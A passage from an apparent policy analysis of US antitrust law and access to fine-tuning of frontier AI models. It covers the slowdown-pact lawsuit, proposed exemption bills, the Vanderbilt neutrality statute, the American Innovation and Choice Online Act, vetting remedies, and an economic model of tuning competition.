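The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and the leaders of the other three companies responded favourably. Amodei acknowledged that some safety discussions would need a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law, but Sam Altman of OpenAI said the work could begin without one. In their complaint, quoted in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They point out that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency compelled the companies to act.

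The plaintiffs still have to show that these statements amount to an agreement. Praising a competitor's idea is different from promising to follow it, and none of the quoted statements includes a date or a limit. OpenAI's head of policy confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This helps the plaintiffs, but the work may have been about safety standards. There seems to be no ruling in the case yet.

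US officials have been unsympathetic to the request for an exemption. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He feared that regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let established companies cooperate. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the same suspicion in the wider administration.

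Some members of Congress are more receptive. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would let companies share information about listed dangers, such as biological weapons and theft of models by China. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the release, use or training of AI if they first notified the Justice Department. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce those dangers.

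The bill doesn't mention customization, but fine-tuning is a form of training, so the wording could cover an agreement not to tune models for certain customers. Developers that jointly refused to tune models on virus data might well qualify. If they also refused the contract-review firm, they would struggle to show that it posed any of the dangers the bill lists.

Two details of the bill would worry an excluded firm. The bill says that its protection for sharing information does not permit boycotts, but it doesn't say the same about agreements to limit AI. The notices to the Justice Department would also be secret, so although the firm could still sue over conduct outside the exemption, it might never learn that the developers had agreed on anything.

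No AI antitrust exemption seems to have become law by early December. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that broader Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of September.

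### Safer ways to cooperate

Developers can adopt common safety checks without new legislation. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about coordinated slowdowns and quoted them anonymously. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One said that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also argues that existing law leaves developers more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

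The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaborations between competitors in late 2024 and began seeking public comment on a replacement in February 2026. Just Security reported that the agencies had issued nothing on AI security by August, and no new guidelines seem to have appeared since.

Companies can get a more specific answer by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe a plan before carrying it out, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Singh suggests that a review of Glasswing could examine what information the partners exchange, how long their exclusive access lasts and whether they use the model only to fix security flaws. Developers could submit the audit they propose to share, along with a promise that each will decide separately which firms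 may customize its models.

These letters often take months, which is a long time when a model may be out of date within a year. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, the department promised to answer urgent requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information, and it cleared several joint efforts to supply protective equipment and medicines. Even after a favourable letter, the department can change its mind, and customers, competitors and state governments can still sue.

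An independent standards body could set the common criteria, so that developers don't write the rules for their own competitors. People with no stake in who passes would need to set its safety requirements, and developers shouldn't be able to outvote everyone else. In the 1980s, steel companies recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring in buildings. They won 394 to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued the largest steel-pipe producer, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give that producer antitrust immunity. The Court said that private safety standards can benefit competition if they are based on objective expert judgment and set through a procedure that guards against bias.

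Federal law gives some protection to standards bodies that notify the government. Courts must judge their standard-setting by its effects, and a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. Developers that take part do not get all of this protection, so they should leave one another free to accept customers that lack the certificate. A promise to refuse every such customer would recreate the problem in *Radiant Burners*.

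## Which remedies would keep access fair without removing safeguards?

Vetting can stay strict and still be fair to rivals if a developer publishes its general criteria, decides by a deadline, gives reasons and puts its own products through the same safety tests. An outsider with access to the developer's records would have to check that it meets these conditions. A legal duty to treat similar customers alike would protect rivals more, but the most detailed proposal for one doesn't define "similar" and has a badly drafted exception for misuse.

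### The Vanderbilt neutrality proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan's proposal for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy research group, includes a model statute. They based its general rule on the US law that governs telephone companies. Under the rule, an AI model provider could not engage in "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, access, speed, reliability or the model versions it offers. The rule also covers customers that the provider owns, has invested in or partners with, so OpenAI, for example, could not favour Harvey over similar legal start-ups.

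The statute would also ban five specific practices:

- selling access to a model in a bundle with an unrelated product
- favouring affiliated companies when computing power or other resources are scarce
- charging customers for switching to another model or for using several at once
- using nonpublic business information from a customer's application to compete with it
- making access conditional on any of these practices

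Providers would have to publish their prices, including discounts, and their policies on denying service and giving priority. They could still charge more for better service if they offered it on the open market, so an invitation-only tier would not qualify. Publishing every discount is risky when three companies make most of the sales, because each could watch the others' prices and have less reason to undercut them.

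Ramzanali and Rajan's proposed statute would not require a provider to serve companies that foreign adversaries control or that appear on government sanctions and security lists. Its exception for misuse contains a drafting error. Under that exception, nothing in the statute requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", but no other clause would have required that. Ramzanali and Rajan evidently meant to permit such protection, since they call elsewhere for exceptions covering fraud and security risks. Under the current wording, a developer that turned away a dangerous customer would have to argue that its discrimination was reasonable.

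The statute has no size threshold, and its definition of a foundation model is broad enough to cover most machine-learning software. If the contract-review firm sold access to a small model of its own, it would have the same duties as Google. Ramzanali and Rajan do not specify who would enforce the rule. They prefer an act of Congress to an FTC regulation or voluntary promises, because companies would challenge a regulation in court and have little reason to make promises.

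### Does it cover customization, and who is similar to whom?

The statute probably covers customization, but it never mentions fine-tuning, and Ramzanali and Rajan mostly describe a rule for API calls. Its general rule extends to services "for or in connection with" customers, and its ban on favouring affiliates covers any feature of a model, so a court could treat tuning as a service or a feature. A developer would reply that tuning creates a new model, while the rule concerns equal use of existing ones. Congress could resolve the question by adding customization to the list of practices.

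There is a similar gap for the developer's own products. Ramzanali and Rajan want the rule to cover a provider's own uses of its model, but the statute protects "customers". A subsidiary that buys access is a customer, but a team building a coding agent inside the same company may not be. Unless the statute named internal teams, a developer could argue that its own agent falls outside the comparison.

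"Similarly situated" has no definition either, so a developer could interpret it so narrowly that no two customers match. A workable definition would compare the model the customers want to tune, their training data, their intended use and their security. A contract-review firm that trains on clauses would then be similar to a bank that trains on loan agreements, but not to a laboratory that trains on virus data. A customer's size would matter only if it affected security, and whether it competes with the developer's own applications would not matter.

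Under that definition, differences in risk are part of the comparison itself, which affects who has to prove what. The rejected firm would normally have to show that it resembles an approved one, while the developer would have to prove that an exception applies. Since the firm can't see other applicants' files, an authority would need the power to obtain them.

Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf's ordinary access to its models. That seems less certain, because Anthropic could have argued that a company OpenAI was about to buy is not in the same position as an independent toolmaker. If ownership never counted, Anthropic might have to serve OpenAI itself, so the statute should distinguish rivals in applications from rivals that develop frontier models.

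### The American Innovation and Choice Online Act

On 10 June 2026, six senators from both parties introduced a broader bill, a new version of the *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the largest online platforms from favouring their own products. It would cover companies with average annual revenue of at least $175 billion whose platform reaches at least 34 percent of Americans over 12 or of households. Brookings put OpenAI's annual revenue at around $20 billion in March 2026, so the bill would not apply to OpenAI for now. Google is large enough, but it is unclear whether selling model tuning to businesses counts as running an online platform.

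If the U.S. Senate bill did apply, a developer could not restrict or unreasonably delay a business customer's access to software features that its own competing products use. An example would be a developer that tunes a model for its own coding agent but refuses to tune it for a rival. However, the bill does not require a company to license its intellectual property. The developer would argue that tuning amounts to a licence, and the rival would answer that it does not, because the rival never receives the weights.

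A company could defend a restriction as necessary for safety or security, but only with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than courts use in most civil cases. It would have to apply the restriction consistently, tailor it narrowly, and show that it was not a pretext and that no less anticompetitive measure would work. It would also need records, written before or during the restriction, that describe its purpose and the danger. Hilti would have failed that requirement because it relied on a technical report written after its fine.

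For the access rule, the company would have to prove its conduct did not materially harm competition. The Congressional Research Service's *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act* describes a similar shift in the burden of proof in the 2022 version. A court could order a company to change its conduct for up to 120 days while a case continues, and would aim to reach a final judgment within a year. Penalties would range from 1 to 10 percent of the company's US revenue during the violation.

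A rejected firm could not sue under the bill, because only the Justice Department, the FTC and state attorneys general could bring cases. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA)*, presents this limit as a safeguard and says the bill gives agencies no power to dictate AI development. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, objects that this arrangement would give the Trump administration sweeping new power, according to MLex's *US Big Tech bill turns content moderation disputes into antitrust enforcement* (2026).

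Chuck Grassley, one of the bill's sponsors, chairs the committee that has it, but Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) reported renewed industry resistance. Liu and Marar (2026) also opposed the bill in *When rare bipartisanship threatens US tech leadership*. Brookings had judged in March that Congress was unlikely to pass such a law.

### Published criteria, deadlines and walls

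Developers could adopt some remedies without waiting for Congress. **Published criteria and written reasons for rejections** would help firms that don't apply because they can't judge their chances, and would make it harder to pass off discrimination as a safety decision. Both are cheap. If a developer rejects 200 firms a year and each letter takes two hours at $100 an hour, the letters cost $40,000 a year. A developer could get around the duty with vague criteria, or with a requirement that only large companies can meet, such as $1 billion of insurance. This would be easier to notice if the developer also had to report how many rivals it had approved and rejected.

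A deadline for handling applications protects a firm from losing customers while it waits. The staff required depends on the number of applications. If 60 arrive each month and each takes an engineer a week, a developer needs about 14 engineers to keep up. A developer could evade the deadline by asking for more documents on the last day, or by approving the firm and then leaving it in a queue for computing power. Training should therefore have to start by the deadline, with only one pause allowed for missing information. Automatically approving an overdue application would be reckless if the firm wanted to train a model on virus data, so overdue high-risk applications should go to an outside reviewer instead.

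A wall between the vetting staff and the product teams would reduce rivals' fear of being copied by keeping their plans and training data away from the people who could copy them. But the developer's coding team may know most about the dangers of a coding model, and a strict wall would stop the vetting staff from asking that team about a particular applicant. Executives who supervise both sides can also pass on information or push for a refusal.

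Logs of who opened each applicant's file would help keep that information from competing product teams, as would a rule that vetting staff can't move to one of those teams for a year. There seems to be no published evidence on how well such measures work at AI developers. Even if they worked perfectly, the company would still have the same commercial reason to turn rivals away.

### Equal rules, fair terms and separation

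**Equal rules for the developer's own products** deal directly with self-preferencing. Before selling a product that runs on a tuned model, the developer would have to put that model through the tests it requires of outsiders, which might delay its own launches. A developer could try to avoid the rule by calling the training research or a general improvement to the model. The rule should therefore apply once outside customers use the product, whatever the developer calls the training.

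**Supply on fair terms** stops a developer from approving a rival and then charging it a prohibitive price. A regulator could compare the rival's price with what other customers pay. If there are no other customers, it could test whether an equally efficient company could pay the developer's price for the model, charge what the developer charges for its own application and still break even. This test requires detailed cost records, and the result changes with each new model. The developer could also keep the price low but make the service slow or unreliable.

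**Separation** would require the developer to sell its application business or stay out of applications. It is the most far-reaching remedy, because a developer without a coding agent has little reason to exclude companies that make one. Brookings rejects a ban on entering applications, pointing out that developers bring unusual skills to fields such as coding. Separation would also make it harder for the model and agent teams to work together. If the application business's new owner then signed an exclusive contract with the developer, much of the problem would return.

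Courts are also reluctant to break companies up. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a federal judge rejected a break-up of Google's advertising technology business that month. Requiring developers to separate their customization business would be hard to justify before they have tried milder rules.

### What economic theory says about competing on a tuned model

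*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how rules that increase competition could affect fine-tuning. One provider sells fine-tuning and use of the tuned AI models to two competing firms. The provider first sets a fee per unit of training data and a fee per use. The firms then choose how much data to train on, see each other's quality and set their prices before customers buy.

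A firm that trains on V units of data gets a product of quality q, equal to the original model's quality plus V. The training costs the provider F × V² in computing power, and preparing the data costs the firm D × V², so each additional unit costs more than the last. Demand for the first firm's product is:

demand₁ = 1 − p₁ − s(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + t(q₁ − q₂)

Qian and colleagues consider three interventions in a market with two firms. The first is a rule that makes customers more willing to switch to the other firm for a lower price, such as requiring firms to show full prices upfront. The second is a rule that makes customers more willing to switch for better quality, such as banning exaggerated claims about AI products. The third is a subsidy for computing power.

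Stronger price competition helps customers only when F + 2D is high. The table shows the equations' results for invented costs, with the original model's quality and t both set to 1. Consumer surplus is the value customers get beyond what they pay.

| F + 2D | s | Data used (V) | Product price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.61 | 1.09 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.53 | 1.04 |
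| 4 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 1.47 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.19 | 1.40 | 0.62 |

When s doubles, firms cut their prices, earn less from each sale and have less reason to pay for tuning. The provider lowers its tuning fee to encourage them, but not enough to offset this. If tuning is cheap, firms were already doing a lot of it, so quality falls by 0.11 while price falls by only 0.08, and customers are worse off. If tuning is expensive, firms were doing little of it anyway, so quality falls by only 0.02 while price falls by 0.07, and customers are better off.

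Stronger quality competition always helps customers in this model, because firms tune more. It also raises the provider's profit and lowers the firms' profits. Stronger price competition can raise the firms' profits if the provider cuts its fees by more than the firms lose in revenue.

In the paper's model, subsidies always lead to more tuning and benefit customers, but the benefit exceeds the public cost only when F + 2D is low and the subsidy is not too large. Parts of the paper's policy advice contradict its propositions by reversing the cost conditions for price competition and subsidies. Beijing covers up to 30 percent of some companies' computing costs, and Shenzhen up to 50 percent.

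The model can't show whether an access rule would work. Its provider has no application of its own and therefore no rival to exclude. Both firms can always buy tuning at the same price, and neither can turn to an open-weight model. The model also includes no safety risk that could justify a refusal. But in the model, more competition among applications can mean less tuning, so a regulator that opened access to customization should check product quality as well as prices.

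### A coding company is refused

In a hypothetical case, a company with 15 employees makes a coding agent for hospital software. It wants to tune a developer's newest model on 2,000 past repairs to its customers' programs. The developer refuses, saying the training could make the model better at attacking software. But the developer has already tuned a version of the same model on similar repairs for a coding agent that it sells.

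If the developer gives a specific reason for refusing, the company can respond to it. It might find that 150 of the repairs involve security flaws, remove those repairs, and apply again. A deadline would get the company an answer sooner, and an information barrier would keep its list of hospital customers away from the developer's coding team. These remedies would not stop a developer determined to keep the company out.

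Giving the developer's and the company's models the same test would help more. The developer could train the company's model on a closed system, at the company's expense, then give that model and its own tuned model the same 3,000 requests for help with attacks. If its own model complied with 12 and the company's with 15, the difference could easily be chance and would not justify denying the company access. If the company's model complied with 90, the developer could withhold it until further training or filters fixed the problem. Because the developer hosts both models, it could also monitor the company's use after approval.

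Under the Vanderbilt statute, the company would argue that it is in the same position as the developer's own agent, but it might lose if a court decided that an internal team is not a customer. The company could use the American Innovation and Choice Online Act only if the developer were as large as Google and an agency were willing to bring the case. The developer could defend itself with an internal report, written before the refusal, showing that training on repairs had doubled the model's success at attacks. A report the developer ordered after the company complained would not be enough.

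Suppose the company wins access, and the developer sells its own agent for $20 a month per user. If other costs are $6 per user for both firms, the company can pay at most $14 for the model without losing money at that price. If the developer charged $16, the company would lose $2 a month on every user and be little better off than without access. A rule requiring fair terms would prevent this, but the courts' approach in linkLine would not unless the developer already had a duty to deal.

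If the developer had to sell its coding agent, it would no longer have a commercial reason to stop a rival from customizing its model. But the new owner would probably need years to take over the business, and by then the model would be obsolete. The developer could instead let the rival train the model in a closed environment, then run the same tests on the result that it runs on its own models. The rival could have an answer within weeks, and the developer could still withhold a dangerous model.

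### Objections to access rules

The worry in *Trinko* that forced sharing discourages investment applies to access rules too. Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, similarly argue that a company that must share the data it collects may stop collecting it. Developers also need revenue. Brookings cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI products must bring in $650 billion a year for investors to earn a 10 percent return on AI infrastructure, and an argument that much of that revenue has to come from applications.

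An access rule for tuning takes less from a developer than forced data sharing would, because the developer keeps its weights and still charges for both training and use. In the earlier example of the rival toolmaker, refusing access raised the developer's profit by $1.4 million. A duty to supply would remove that gain but leave the developer the $4 million a year it earned from the rival. No one seems to have measured how much investment in frontier models depends on profits from excluding rivals.

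The rules could also push developers to approve risky customers. Under the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a company with $100 billion in annual US revenue would owe at least $1 billion for a wrongful refusal lasting a year, and nothing for a careless approval. The bill also makes refusals harder to defend by requiring stronger proof than the usual civil standard. If a judge thought it 65 percent likely that a refusal was necessary, the developer would win under the usual standard but probably lose under the bill's.

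Lawmakers could reduce this pressure by using the usual standard for severe dangers such as biological weapons, and by letting developers pause an application while they run tests. They could also penalize only developers that refused a customer without honest evidence of danger. Even then, an honest developer might approve a doubtful customer to avoid a lawsuit.

Abbott and Marar also warn against regulating a market that is still changing. They favour "permissionless innovation", in which authorities wait for identifiable harm and then apply existing antitrust law. They note that 17 laboratories had surpassed GPT-4 by November 2024. They cite research linking the EU's 2018 privacy law to fewer new firms, less venture capital and a larger market share for the biggest companies, which can spread compliance costs over more sales.

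No refusal of customization has been documented, which is a good reason to wait before passing a broad statute. The evidence on compliance costs supports exempting small providers, which the Vanderbilt statute does not do. But Abbott and Marar are more confident in existing US law than rejected firms can be, and they acknowledge that refusal-to-deal cases are generally hard to win. Published criteria and deadlines carry less risk, because a regulator can easily change them if the market changes. A statute could also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

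Developers might respond to an equal-treatment rule by closing customization to everyone, though closures have other causes too. OpenAI is closing its self-serve platform without any such rule. If the rule compared only outside customers, a developer could comply by rejecting them all while still tuning models for itself. If it also covered the developer's own products, rejecting outside customers would not be enough to comply. The developer might then stop tuning for its own products too, which would make everyone's products worse.

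Closing a service costs a developer more when the service has many customers. If 40 customers each bring in $100,000 of profit a year, a developer that closed the service to avoid supplying one rival would give up $4 million, more than the $1.4 million it gained by refusing the toolmaker. With five such customers, it would give up only $500,000, so an access rule is most likely to lead developers to close small vetted tiers.
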